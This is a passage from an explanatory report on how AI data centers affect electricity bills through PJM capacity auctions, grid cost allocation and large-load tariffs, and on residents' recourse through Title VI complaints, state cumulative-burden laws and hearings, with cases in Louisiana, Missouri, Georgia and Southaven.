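| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 16.4 | 6.3 |

PJM's forecasts of peak demand rose far less than the prices. Its *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2024) forecast a peak of 153,883 MW for 2025/26, up 2.2% from the year before. For 2028/29, PJM expected 165,954 MW. It attributes about 30 of the 32 GW of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030 to data centers.

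The latest auction, in July 2026, ended 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs to meet its reliability standard of one shortage event in ten years. PJM (2026) said the shortfall means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought.

### The auction with and without data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, estimates the effect of data centers by solving each capacity auction twice. The first run uses the actual offers from power plants and PJM's actual demand forecast. The second keeps the offers the same but removes data center demand from the forecast. The firm attributes the difference in total payments to data centers. That difference was $9.3 billion for 2025/26, according to RTO Insider, and $29.4 billion over four auctions, or 46% of the total, based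 on figures in Howland (2026), *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*.

In the 2025/26 auction, data center demand raised the amount of capacity bought by 1.7% and the payments by 174%. These percentages imply an average price of about $110 per megawatt per day without data centers, compared with an actual average of about $297, which is above $269.92 because prices were higher in some areas. By the monitor's numbers, the average price would have more than doubled from about $41 the year before even without data centers, which account for roughly three-quarters of the actual increase.

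The monitor's estimates fall from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion over the four auctions because the cap limits what customers pay, and therefore how much of an increase can be attributed to data centers, not because data centers became less important. Lahvis and colleagues report that data centers raised payments in the 2027/28 auction by 65.5% with the cap and would have raised them by 283% without it.

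Households pay only some of the $29.4 billion. Other businesses pay a large part, and data centers pay the higher price on their own use. PJM notes that the auction total overstates what customers pay, since some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts. New Jersey's customers have little of this protection.

Rerunning the auction with the same offers also assumes that power plant owners would have made those offers without data centers. Several more years of low prices might have persuaded some owners to close old plants, which would have made the price without data centers higher than the monitor calculates. PJM has disputed the monitor's work on other grounds. After the monitor criticized the rules of the 2025/26 auction, PJM (2024) replied that changes the monitor had earlier recommended would have raised prices to the maximum everywhere.

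Some industry analysts put most of the blame on PJM. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimates that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This is largely compatible with the monitor's view, because if PJM undercounts its supply, the market is tighter than it should be and the same data center raises the price more. When supply is this tight, correcting the model or reducing data center demand could each remove much of the increase, so the shares that people assign to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

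Supply has also been slow to respond. New gas projects in PJM have taken an average of 7.4 years to go from application to connection agreement, according to a study that Lahvis and colleagues cite, while a data center can be running in two or three years. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) argues that the market was designed for gradual growth and could not handle a sudden surge. PJM attributes its shortfall to data center growth and supply chain problems, which is probably the fairest short explanation.

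### What the auction costs a household

Take a household that draws 3 kW when the grid is at its peak, and whose supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price. A price of $325 per megawatt per day is 32.5 cents per kilowatt per day, so for a year the household pays

$$3\ \text{kW} \times \$0.325 \times 365 \approx \$356.$$

An adjustment for reserves and plant reliability would lower this estimate by about 6%. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, the same household would have paid $32 a year, so the increase is $324 a year, or $27 a month. If data centers account for 38% of the current cost, as the monitor estimates for the latest auction, they add about $11 a month.

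Without the cap, the household would pay $607 a year. The cap therefore saves it about $250, but it also makes building new plants less profitable, which PJM warns can reduce investment. Households may not lose much new supply, though, because even the uncapped price might have been too low to bring in many new plants. The consulting firm Brattle estimated that investors might need at least $633 per megawatt per day to build for 2028/29. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, expected capacity payments to total $163 billion by 2033 and calculated that existing plants would get 93% of the money, which leaves only 7% for new ones.

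### Grid upgrades that everyone pays for

A data center may need a new substation or a stronger line many miles away. Utilities usually charge a customer for equipment that only that customer uses, but they treat most high-voltage lines as benefiting the whole network. For its largest lines, the grid operator PJM charges half the cost to all utilities in proportion to their peak demand, and the other half according to who uses the line.

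Suppose a utility whose customers have a combined peak demand of 9,500 MW builds a line, at $60 million a year, to serve a new 500 MW data center. If the utility divides the cost in proportion to peak demand, the data center pays 5%, or $3 million a year, and its other customers pay $57 million a year for a line they didn't need.

The cost of a power line is rarely easy to assign, since a line built for one customer often makes the grid more reliable for others too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted about $4.3 billion in 2024 for connecting data centers to the transmission network in seven PJM states, and found that utilities were passing the cost on to customers generally.

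### Paying for demand that never arrives

Someone still has to pay for a power plant or power line that turns out to be unnecessary. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's ratepayers, warned that existing customers will be at significant risk of bearing these stranded costs if data center companies suffer major losses. Households can't easily avoid the costs by switching to another grid.

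Nearly half the cost of three recent PJM auctions was for data center demand that did not exist yet. PJM's market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total to data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026). Of that, $21.3 billion was for forecast demand above the existing level, according to Utility Dive. The auctions buy capacity in advance because power plants take time to build, but the forecasts have been too low in some areas and too high in others. In summer 2025, demand from large customers was 14% higher than forecast in northern Illinois and 12% higher in Dominion's territory, which includes most of Virginia's data centers. In three other areas, none of the forecast additions appeared.

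Overbuying is already an issue. Early in 2026, four utilities owned by the power company AEP asked federal regulators to let them sell up to 750 MW of capacity. The market monitor and a group of power producers said the utilities seemed to have acquired it for data centers that did not materialize, Utility Dive reported. PJM also lowered its 2027/28 demand forecast after holding that year's auction, according to Charles River Associates, a consulting firm.

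The same argument now surrounds the next auction, which covers the year from June 2029. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists a forecast peak of 171,916 MW and a price cap of $337.83. *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026) reports that bidding opens on December 9, 2026, and that consumer advocates from five states have asked for a delay because the forecast includes data centers that may never open. The market monitor also wants a delay and warns of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026). If PJM left the data centers out and they opened anyway, it would have even less reserve than it does now.

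An auction commits customers for only one year at a time, but they bear the risk for much longer when a utility builds its own plant.

### Meta and Entergy in Louisiana

Entergy, Louisiana's largest electric utility, is building three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, mainly to supply Meta's campus in the northeast of the state. The plants cost about $3.2 billion, and state regulators approved them by four votes to one in August 2025. The campus has grown since then, but these figures cover only the first three plants. Meta agreed to cover the plants' costs under a 15-year contract, but all of Entergy's Louisiana customers will help pay for a related transmission line that costs about $550 million.

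Gas plants of this kind usually last at least 30 years. If Entergy recovers their cost evenly over 30 years, half of it, or $1.6 billion, will still be outstanding when the contract ends. If Meta then left and nobody else needed the power, the remaining cost would average about $1,450 for each of Entergy's roughly 1.1 million customers in the state, before interest and Entergy's profit.

That is close to the worst case. Meta could renew, another large customer could take its place, or Entergy could close older plants and use these instead. A gas plant that is half paid off could even be a bargain. But Entergy's other customers carry the risk without having chosen it. Meta's lease on the campus buildings initially runs for only four years, with options to extend. Leaving early would not cancel Meta's obligations under the electricity contract, so other customers are protected for the contract's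 15 years. After that, they depend on the market for computing in the 2040s.

### When a large customer lowers bills

Much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Poles, wires and power plants cost about the same to own whether customers use them heavily or lightly, so another customer can reduce everyone's share. Let $F$ be the yearly cost of the existing system and $Q$ the existing peak demand. A new customer adds demand $q$ and extra cost $C$. If everyone pays the same rate, other customers' bills fall when

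$$\frac{C}{q} < \frac{F}{Q},$$

that is, when the newcomer costs less per kilowatt to serve than the existing customers do on average.

Suppose the grid of the utility with the 9,500 MW peak costs $600 million a year, or about $63 per kilowatt of peak demand. A household with a 3 kW peak pays about $190 a year toward the grid. Adding the 500 MW data center and its line, which costs $60 million a year, brings the total to $660 million over 10,000 MW, and the household pays $198. If the line cost only $20 million a year, the household would pay $186. The household pays more than it did before the data center only if the line costs more than about $32 million a year.

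Until recently, new demand probably lowered electricity prices more often than it raised them. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle compared US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that a 10% increase in demand was associated with an average price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The study covers all growth in demand, not only data centers, and cheap electricity may itself attract large customers. An average price can also fall simply because more of the power goes to big users, who pay less per kilowatt-hour than households. More importantly, the data end in 2024, before the first of PJM's high auction prices took effect in June 2025.

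A 2025 study by the consulting firm E3, which Amazon commissioned, found that Amazon's data centers paid their utilities more than it cost to serve them. A typical 100 MW site produced a surplus of about $3.4 million a year. Amazon has an interest in that result, but it is plausible for a utility with spare capacity and a well-designed rate. The Virginia state audit that examined data centers' water use also found, in 2024, that data centers were then paying the costs they caused, but that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, not counting inflation.

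The Virginia findings help reconcile the other evidence. When the grid has spare capacity, the first few data centers share its fixed costs and other customers benefit. Once that capacity is used up, each new data center requires plants and lines that cost more than the old ones did, and other customers are worse off. Gas plants planned for 2026 and 2027 cost $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt, according to figures Lahvis and colleagues collected. By early 2026, some estimates for new plants had reached about $3,000 per kilowatt. Capacity auctions make the change more abrupt because the scarcity price applies to all customers' power, not only the new data center's. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore shows higher costs in PJM, but it is of little use for judging a utility elsewhere that has idle plants.

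### Who feels a higher bill most

Energy burden is the share of its income that a household spends on home energy. In 2020, the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, a research group, put the median at 3.1% for all US households and 8.1% for low-income ones. The group considers anything above 6% a high burden.

The extra $27 a month from PJM's auction equals 1.6% of income for a family that earns $20,000 a year, and 0.2% for one that earns $150,000. A poor family may use less electricity than a rich one, but rarely only a seventh as much. It is also more likely to rent, and a tenant can't replace an inefficient heater or insulate the attic. In the same study, the median energy burden was 43% higher for Black households than for white households. Higher bills can therefore affect racial groups unequally even though the newest data centers are mostly in white, rural places.

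Discounts for low-income customers can help, but other customers usually pay for them. Bills have also become an election issue, since they reach many voters who have never seen a data center.

### Contracts for large customers

Many states now use large-load tariffs, which are special rates and contract terms for very big customers. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, has one of the best-known tariffs. Ohio's utility commission approved it in July 2025 for new data centers above 25 MW. It has four main protections.

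- **Minimum payment.** The data center pays for at least 85% of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less.
- **Contract length.** The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including a period of up to four years in which the data center builds up to its full demand.
- **Exit fee.** A customer that cancels or can't meet its obligations pays a fee.
- **Collateral.** The customer has to show that it is financially able to pay, and the utility can require security if its credit is weak.

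A company that reserves 100 MW but uses only 40 would still pay for 85 if its minimum charge were set at 85% of reserved capacity. At $7 per kilowatt per month, that is about $7.1 million a year. If the utility spent $50 million on equipment for this customer, seven years of minimum payments would recover it. A customer that left after three years would have paid about $21 million. An exit fee equal to three more years of payments would bring the total to about $43 million, and other customers would have to cover the remaining $7 million. A bankrupt company might not pay the fee, so the collateral it has posted matters as much as the size of the fee.

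Technology companies objected that the tariff singles out data centers from other large customers, and proposed different terms. After the commission approved it, data center requests to AEP Ohio fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. The size of the drop suggests that many requests were speculative, which supports the advocates' complaint about forecasts, although some of the developers who withdrew may have had real projects they could build more cheaply elsewhere.

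AEP Ohio owns power lines but not power plants, so its tariff mainly protects other customers from paying for unused lines. Dominion's new rate class in Virginia also covers generation. From January 2027, customers with demand of 25 MW or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity. Some companies have also promised to cover their own costs, but a tariff is easier to enforce.

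None of these terms deals with scarcity. A data center can pay every bill on time and still raise the auction price for everyone else. Preventing that takes new supply or an agreement that the data center will use less power when supply is short.

### What federal regulators have decided

PJM proposed a "backstop" purchase of about 6.8 GW from new plants at a price fixed for 15 years, with the cost divided among areas according to how fast their demand is growing. Unless states then assigned the cost to data centers, PJM would use a default method that could spread it over all customers, including those who already face higher auction prices. PJM said the plan's success depended on states preventing cost shifts (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). FERC approved only part of the plan in September 2026 because of concerns about how it divided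 the costs, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). New plants would relieve the shortage, but a 15-year price would also commit customers to paying for longer, even if the demand doesn't come.

PJM's other plan, which FERC mostly rejected in October, would have let data centers connect early if they cut their use first in a shortage. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, welcomes the rejection and points to a private deal between Google and the power company Constellation for 890 MW of new nuclear supply. Such deals help other customers when the supply really is new. But shortages usually last only a few hours, and a data center that can pause some of its work or run on batteries during them could avoid the need for a plant that would sit idle most of the year. Without a workable version of PJM's plan, households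 stay exposed until somebody builds more plants.

Federal rules on connecting large customers are also unfinished, because the grid operators' November proposals need FERC's approval. Data centers that share a site with a power plant may rely on the grid for backup without paying much toward it. According to Energy Central, FERC issued a major order on such sites in December 2025, and in April 2026 it told PJM to do more work on its rules. *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'* (Howland, 2026) reports that in July FERC set deadlines for new reliability standards for data centers. These standards matter because large computing sites can switch to backup power all at once. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center demand in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds after a fault on a power line.

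Even after FERC finishes, each state's utility commission will decide how much of the remaining cost its households pay, but New Jersey's commission has no authority over a data center in Virginia that raises electricity prices in both states.

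## Civil rights complaints

Residents of a mostly Black neighborhood who suspect that officials would never have approved the same data center next to white families can file a complaint under federal civil rights law. The law covers less than environmental justice does because it prohibits discrimination based on race and a few other traits, but not poverty. Since January 2025, the federal government has been repealing the rules that would have helped such residents most.

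### Intent and impact

Discriminatory intent means officials made a decision because of race. Disparate impact means a policy disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

Suppose a county of 100,000 people, 30,000 of them Black, wants land for five data centers. Its planners give each parcel points for a nearby substation, industrial zoning and a low price, then pick the five parcels with the most points without ever discussing race. But in the 1950s the county put its industrial zones beside Black neighborhoods, so 7,000 of the 10,000 people who live within a mile of the chosen parcels are Black. About 23% of the county's Black residents live that close to a data center site, compared with about 4% of everyone else.

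Under the intent test, the planners did not discriminate, even if they saw these numbers before they chose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination requires officials to have acted "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

The county's choice could well fail the impact test, though the percentages alone aren't enough to decide it. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, complainants generally need extensive statistical evidence that the policy caused significant harm to the group. If the policy had a legitimate goal, they must also show that a less discriminatory alternative would have achieved it. If a sixth parcel had an equally good power connection and only 300 neighbors, the county would have a hard time defending its choice. If no such parcel existed, and there was no cheap way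 to reduce the exhaust and noise, the county would probably pass this test too.

Real cases are harder to classify. Mahoney reported that developers who had failed in a mostly white county turned to Colleton County, South Carolina, where Black residents are preparing to fight the project. Looking for a place with weaker opposition is not a racial motive in the legal sense, even if race helps explain why the opposition is weaker. Courts do accept circumstantial evidence of discriminatory intent. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court listed several kinds, including an effect that falls more heavily on one race, a history of discrimination, and sudden departures from usual procedure. But much of this evidence is in officials' files, and residents may have to sue before they can see it.

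### Who has to obey Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money (section 601) and requires federal agencies to write rules that carry out the ban (section 602). President Kennedy had argued that since taxpayers of all races contribute to public funds, the government should not spend those funds in ways that support discrimination.

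A recipient is anyone who gets federal financial assistance, usually a grant. State environmental agencies are recipients, and so are many cities and counties. The ban covers everything a recipient agency does, including work the grant doesn't pay for. A technology company that buys its own land and turbines is normally not a recipient.

Each federal agency handles civil rights complaints about recipients of its own grants, so a complaint to the EPA has to concern someone who receives EPA money. This excludes some of the bodies that matter most to people living near data centers. In early 2026 the EPA rejected complaints against the utility commissions of Iowa, Maryland, Minnesota and Wisconsin because the commissions received no EPA money.

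The EPA's rules, in Part 7 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, go further than section 601. They forbid recipients to run a program using "criteria or methods" that have a discriminatory effect, and they apply the same standard to choosing a facility's site. If the imaginary county had an EPA grant, its planners could obey the statute and still break the EPA's rules.

### How a complaint moves through the EPA

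Anyone can file a complaint for free and without a lawyer. It has to be in writing, name a recipient of EPA money (or an applicant for it), and describe an act that would violate the rules if it happened. The complainant has to file within 180 days of the act, although the EPA can extend the deadline for good cause.

The EPA then accepts the complaint, rejects it or refers it to another agency. If it accepts the complaint, it investigates and often negotiates an informal resolution agreement in which the recipient of federal funding promises changes. If the EPA finds a violation and the recipient won't correct it, the agency can cut off the recipient's funding or refer the case to the Justice Department. The complainant gets no damages either way.

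People who live near a proposed site can find it hard to time a complaint. In February 2026 the EPA reviewed a complaint alleging that bills in Prince George's County, Maryland, would speed up approvals and allow unequal siting. It rejected that allegation as unripe because the complainant had not identified anything that had happened as a result of the bills. But residents who wait for something to happen can miss the 180-day filing deadline, for example if a county quietly approves a data center in January and they find out in August.

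Investigations can take many years. The EPA received a complaint against New Mexico's environment department in 2002, reached an agreement in 2017, and closed the case in 2025, according to its *External Civil Rights Docket*, the agency's public list of cases. A dispute over water near Black residents' homes in Georgia moved faster. The EPA rejected and referred the complaint against the city of Conyers in 2022, reached an agreement with Rockdale County in February 2025, and dismissed the complaint against the state's natural resources department in early 2026.

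Complaints rarely succeeded even when the EPA officially supported these rules. Common Dreams (2020) cites an investigation by NBC and the Center for Public Integrity, which found that the agency had rejected or dismissed more than 90% of civil rights complaints. By 2015 the EPA had made one formal finding of discrimination.

### Why residents can't sue over disparate impact

The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that people harmed by a recipient cannot themselves sue over disparate impact. Alabama gave its driver's license exam only in English, and Martha Sandoval argued that this had a discriminatory effect on people from other countries.

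The Court ruled against Sandoval by five votes to four. Earlier cases had let individuals sue under section 601, which bars only intentional discrimination. The Justice Department's disparate-impact rules forbade conduct that section 601 permits, so the majority reasoned that the right to sue under section 601 did not extend to enforcing those rules. The majority found no right to sue in section 602 either, because it gives instructions to agencies and creates no rights for individuals. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the rules were valid. Since then, only the government has been able to enforce them.

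The ruling had an immediate effect on environmental cases. Five days earlier, a federal judge had blocked a cement-grinding plant in a mostly Black and Hispanic part of Camden, New Jersey, because the state had issued its permits without considering whether the plant's effects would fall unequally by race. By the end of the year, an appeals court had overturned the order. Residents can still sue over intentional discrimination, but the Camden residents had won their order without having to prove intent.

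### What has changed since January 2025

In 1994, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address disproportionate environmental harm to minority and low-income people. President Biden expanded on this with a second order in 2023, and President Trump revoked both in January 2025. Residents lost a federal policy that covered poverty, which Title VI does not, but they lost no legal claim because neither order had created a right to sue.

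Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The President told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and told the Attorney General to start repealing them. The order also withdrew the 1966 and 1973 presidential approvals of the Justice Department's own rules.

On December 10, the Department of Justice (2025) repealed its rules that treated unequal results as a violation in themselves. The repeal took effect immediately, with no public comment period. Among other changes, the department removed the word "effect" from its rule on where recipients of federal funding put facilities. Unequal results can still serve as evidence of intent to discriminate.

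The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed on June 11, ending disparate-impact liability under its Title VI rules. The Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services did so on July 24, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Interior, Commerce and Agriculture have also repealed their disparate-impact provisions. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *DOE Fast Tracked Rescissions of Civil Rights Protections* reports that the Energy Department moved to repeal its own in May 2025, but received thousands of comments and had postponed the repeal four times by March 2026.

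The EPA sent its own repeal of the ban on discriminatory effects to the White House for review on August 11, 2026 (Bogardus, 2026, *EPA to trim environmental justice rules*). It does not seem to have issued a final rule yet, so the ban probably remains law. However, a federal court in Louisiana permanently barred the EPA in August 2024 from enforcing disparate-impact or cumulative-impact requirements under Title VI against anyone in that state.

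In practice, the EPA's rule already has little effect. Early in the new administration, the news outlet Sentient reported that the agency's civil rights staff could review and reject complaints but could not open new investigations. The docket is consistent with that report. On April 2, 2026, it listed 50 complaints received since October 2024. The EPA had rejected or referred 32, had not yet reviewed the other 18, and had accepted none. Some of the 32 would have failed under any administration, including one about hydrogen sulfide in Canada. But the agency had accepted at least five complaints from the previous fiscal year, so the lack of acceptances since then is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

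### The complaint from Berkeley, Missouri

Berkeley is a city outside St. Louis with about 8,200 residents, about 85% of them Black. In March 2026 the EPA received a complaint about a data center on North Hanley Road. It accused the developer, Oppidan Investment Company of Minnesota, of building without giving residents a meaningful chance to take part. It also alleged that nobody had studied how exhaust from the diesel generators would affect the surrounding neighborhoods, and that the communities had no agreement to share in the benefits.

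The EPA rejected the complaint on May 4, 2026, five weeks after it arrived, because Oppidan does not receive EPA money. The agency made no judgment about the exhaust or how the developer had treated residents. The repeal of disparate-impact rules did not affect the decision, since even an EPA eager to enforce Title VI would have had to reject the complaint.

The complainant might have done better to name a public body that approved the project or its generators, if that body had EPA funding. But the building was already up, so the approvals may have been more than 180 days old. Almost any site in Berkeley would also have mostly Black neighbors, so a disparity would show up only in a comparison with the rest of St. Louis County. A city government that chose among sites in Berkeley could reply that it had no white neighborhoods to favor.

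### The complaint from Effingham County, Georgia

OpenAI announced plans for a data center in Effingham County, near Savannah, on July 22, 2026 (*Senator Warnock to EPA Administrator Zeldin on Data Centers*, 2026). Five days later, a resident of Guyton, a town in the county, sent the EPA a *Complaint Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2026). The complaint describes Project Camellia as a $20 billion, 3.2-gigawatt campus on 1,400 acres, less than a quarter mile from homes and less than half a mile from Blandford Elementary School.

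This complaint is mainly against the county's Board of Commissioners, but it also names the school district and state and regional planning agencies. It alleges that the county spent five years widening roads and laying sewers, telling residents the work was for new housing while quietly preparing for heavy industry. The resident predicts that low-frequency noise and diesel exhaust will harm children, and points to 8,500 acres of more isolated industrial land where the campus could go. The resident wants an investigation, a halt to permits and zoning for the project, and a federal environmental study.

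The complaint names an alternative site, as a disparate-impact case needs, but it never mentions the race of the people near the campus. It describes a working-class area where families moved after Savannah became too expensive, and a school where 51% of students come from low-income households. Title VI doesn't cover income. In September 2025 the EPA rejected a Texas complaint because neither low income nor a rural location gave the agency jurisdiction.

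The EPA does not seem to have published a decision on the Effingham complaint. If the agency follows the Texas case, it will reject the complaint without considering whether the school is too close. Many host communities would have the same problem, since most planned AI campuses are in whiter, rural places.

In September 2026, Effingham residents sued in state court over an ordinance that lets developers build data centers on industrial land without special conditions (Lee, 2026). They allege that the county skipped two public hearings that its zoning rules require, a claim that doesn't depend on race or income. The residents are not asking the court to stop Project Camellia, according to the Effingham Herald, and the county does not comment on litigation.

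### Whether the law should look at effects

People who support disparate-impact rules point out that officials rarely write down a racial motive and often don't have one. In *Environmental Justice and Civil Rights Advocates’ Response to Petition for Rulemaking*, Chizewer and Cahn (2024) argue that neutral procedures can perpetuate past discrimination. The imaginary county's zoning map does this. The harm also doesn't depend on motive, since diesel smoke hurts a child with asthma just as much when the planners meant well.

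The best example of a successful civil rights complaint is from Chicago, where a scrap-metal recycler was moving from a mostly white, wealthy neighborhood to a mostly Latino and Black one. Complaints to the EPA and the federal housing department led to settlements that required changes to state permitting and city zoning, and residents didn't have to prove in court that anyone had intended to discriminate.

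The Justice Department objects to the rules partly because Congress banned only intentional discrimination and told agencies to carry out that ban, so an agency that also bans unintended effects is making its own law. Supporters can reply that a broad rule catches hidden intent, but the department considers these rules much too broad for that purpose. The legal argument seems strong to me only up to a point, because *Sandoval* left the rules' validity open and agencies applied them for decades while Congress left them alone. Still, a court deciding the question today might well side with the department.

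The department also objects that the rules push officials to consider race. A county can be liable for a disparity it didn't know about, so a careful county will study its decisions by race and may then adjust them by race, which the Constitution usually forbids. A group of state attorneys general called this "racial engineering" in a 2024 petition to the EPA. A statistical disparity can also make officials look bigoted when they only chose sites near power lines. *U.S. DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, by the law firm Pillsbury, notes a tension between the repeal and the Attorney General's July 2025 recommendation that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

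Deciding by race is a more serious worry in hiring or college admissions than in pollution control. An employer who wants more equal results has to change who gets the jobs. A regulator who finds that a plume falls mostly on Black neighborhoods can require SCR equipment on the turbines, and everyone downwind breathes cleaner air. Choosing a site is harder. Moving a data center away from a neighborhood because its residents are Black would be a racial decision, but moving it because the neighborhood already has a refinery would not.

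### Why the NAACP used the Clean Air Act

In theory, the people downwind of the Southaven turbines have a reasonable disparate-impact claim. Black residents make up 76% of the population in the pollution hotspot that Qiang and colleagues mapped, but about 39% of Southaven's, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Lawyer Links Data Center Fight to Civil Rights Legacy* (2026). Selective catalytic reduction, a pollution control, was an obvious alternative because some of the turbines already had it.

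Title VI would still have been a poor tool. Because xAI is a private company, the natural target is the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, which exempted the turbines from permits. Only the EPA could pursue the department over disparate impact, and it was not accepting such complaints. In court, the NAACP would have had to prove that officials exempted the turbines because of the race of the people downwind, when a wish to please a large investor would explain the decision just as well.

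The Clean Air Act lets private parties enforce the law directly against polluters through citizen suits. The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary in April 2026, with lawyers from Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center. To win, it has to show that the turbines needed a permit and ran without one. It doesn't have to show anything about race or motive, and xAI's lack of federal grants is irrelevant. The groups asked for an order against the company and about $124,400 in penalties for each day of violations.

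Abre' Conner, who directs the NAACP's environmental work, told Bloomberg Government that holding polluters accountable fits "within kind of a civil rights framework". But the lawsuit can't resolve the civil rights question, because a company meets the requirement by getting a valid permit, and a plant with a permit can still be upwind of the same neighborhoods. The permanent turbines in Southaven now have a permit.

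### State laws on cumulative burden

New Jersey, where the Camden residents lost, passed a law in 2020 that avoids the question of discrimination. It applies to "overburdened communities", which are small census areas that meet any one of three conditions:

- at least 35% of households have low incomes,
- at least 40% of residents are members of a minority group or a state-recognized tribe, or
- at least 40% of households have limited English.

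A company that wants to build certain kinds of polluting facility in such a place must study the pollution and health problems residents already live with, publish the study and hold a hearing. State regulators then compare the community with others that are less burdened. If a new facility would make the community's total burden higher than theirs, or add to one that is already higher, regulators must refuse the permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community. If an existing plant wants to expand, they can set conditions instead.

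This law avoids several problems with Title VI. It applies to private companies whether or not they receive federal money, and it applies before construction, when moving a project is still cheap. Poor white communities qualify, and nobody has to prove what officials intended or find a statistical link between race and a single decision. New York has a similar law that requires regulators to refuse some permits for new projects that would add more than a minimal amount of pollution to a disadvantaged community with a disproportionate burden.

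New Jersey's law does not list data centers among the facilities it covers. A data center would fall under the law mainly by being a major source of air pollution, which in New Jersey can mean having the potential to emit 25 tons of NOx a year. Southaven's permanent plant, with a limit of about 364 metric tons, would qualify. A data center that takes its power from the grid could stay under the threshold by accepting a permit limit on its diesel generators. A loud hum or higher electricity bills would not bring a data center under the law.

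These laws may also face a federal challenge. Executive Order 14281 directed the Attorney General to identify state laws that impose disparate-impact liability and consider whether federal law overrides them. New Jersey's law doesn't hold anyone liable for discrimination, so it isn't an obvious target, but a court might object to its use of a neighborhood's racial makeup as one of three conditions. A state could leave out race and rely on pollution, health and income, as California does in CalEnviroScreen, and many of the same neighborhoods would still qualify.

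A state law also applies only within that state. New Jersey's applies when the facility is in an overburdened community, so if Mississippi copied it, regulators would look at the neighborhood around the Southaven plant, even though two-thirds of the people in the hotspot live in Tennessee.

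## Consent, hearings and the right to sue

A Memphis family that breathes exhaust from the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, can object on procedural grounds, whatever its race or income. It has no vote in Mississippi, and nobody asked its opinion before the turbines started running.

### What a fair procedure includes

Officials who want to decide fairly about a data center need to do five things. They give people notice of the proposal early enough for them to act. They release the information people need to judge it, such as peak water demand or the number of generators. They hold a hearing while they can still refuse or change the project. They give reasons for their decision and answer the main objections. And they let someone else review the decision on appeal.

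Each part depends on the ones before it. A resident who gets three minutes to speak at a hearing can't say much that is useful if the developer hasn't disclosed what it plans to build, and an appeal is of little use once the project has been built.

A hearing can be fair even if the residents lose. It is a sham only if nothing anyone could have said would have changed the decision. A regulator decides on an air permit by checking whether the plant meets certain standards, so it may properly approve the plant even if 200 people oppose it at the hearing.

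Officials who consult people have to listen to them, but people can say no only when their consent is required. American public hearings are nearly always consultation. If every neighbor's consent were necessary, one person could block a hospital or a sewage plant, so in practice a community consents through a majority vote or its elected representatives.

### Deciding for people in another state

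A town council that approves a data center can reasonably say it acted for the whole town, because even the residents who lost the argument share in the tax revenue and can vote the council out. People across a state line don't share in that revenue and can't vote in the town's elections. The company's own modeling for the permanent Southaven plant projected pollution above a regulatory screening level as far as 20 km from the stacks, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A good part of Memphis is within that distance.

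A defender of the council could reply that almost every large project affects outsiders, and that the council represents the town while the Clean Air Act protects everyone else by setting limits every state must meet. This division of labor seems sensible, but it makes the air permit far more important than it looks, because the permit may be the only step at which anyone has to consider people in the next state. Mississippi skipped that step for the temporary turbines.

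Outsiders have other options. A state or city can petition the EPA to act against a polluter in another state, though here the EPA has taken the company's side in court. Residents can also sue for nuisance, but the Supreme Court held in *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987) that plaintiffs in another state must rely on the law of the state where the pollution starts. That case concerned water pollution, but other courts have applied its reasoning to air. A Memphis family would therefore depend on Mississippi's nuisance law as well as its regulators.

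### Secrecy agreements

Many local officials agree to keep data center developers' plans confidential. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers had signed nondisclosure agreements. The same year, NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that officials had signed such agreements for most of them. Neither sample is random, but the practice is clearly common.

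In Memphis, officials negotiated with xAI for months before the June 2024 announcement, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP. Residents noticed the gas turbines before any official had told them.

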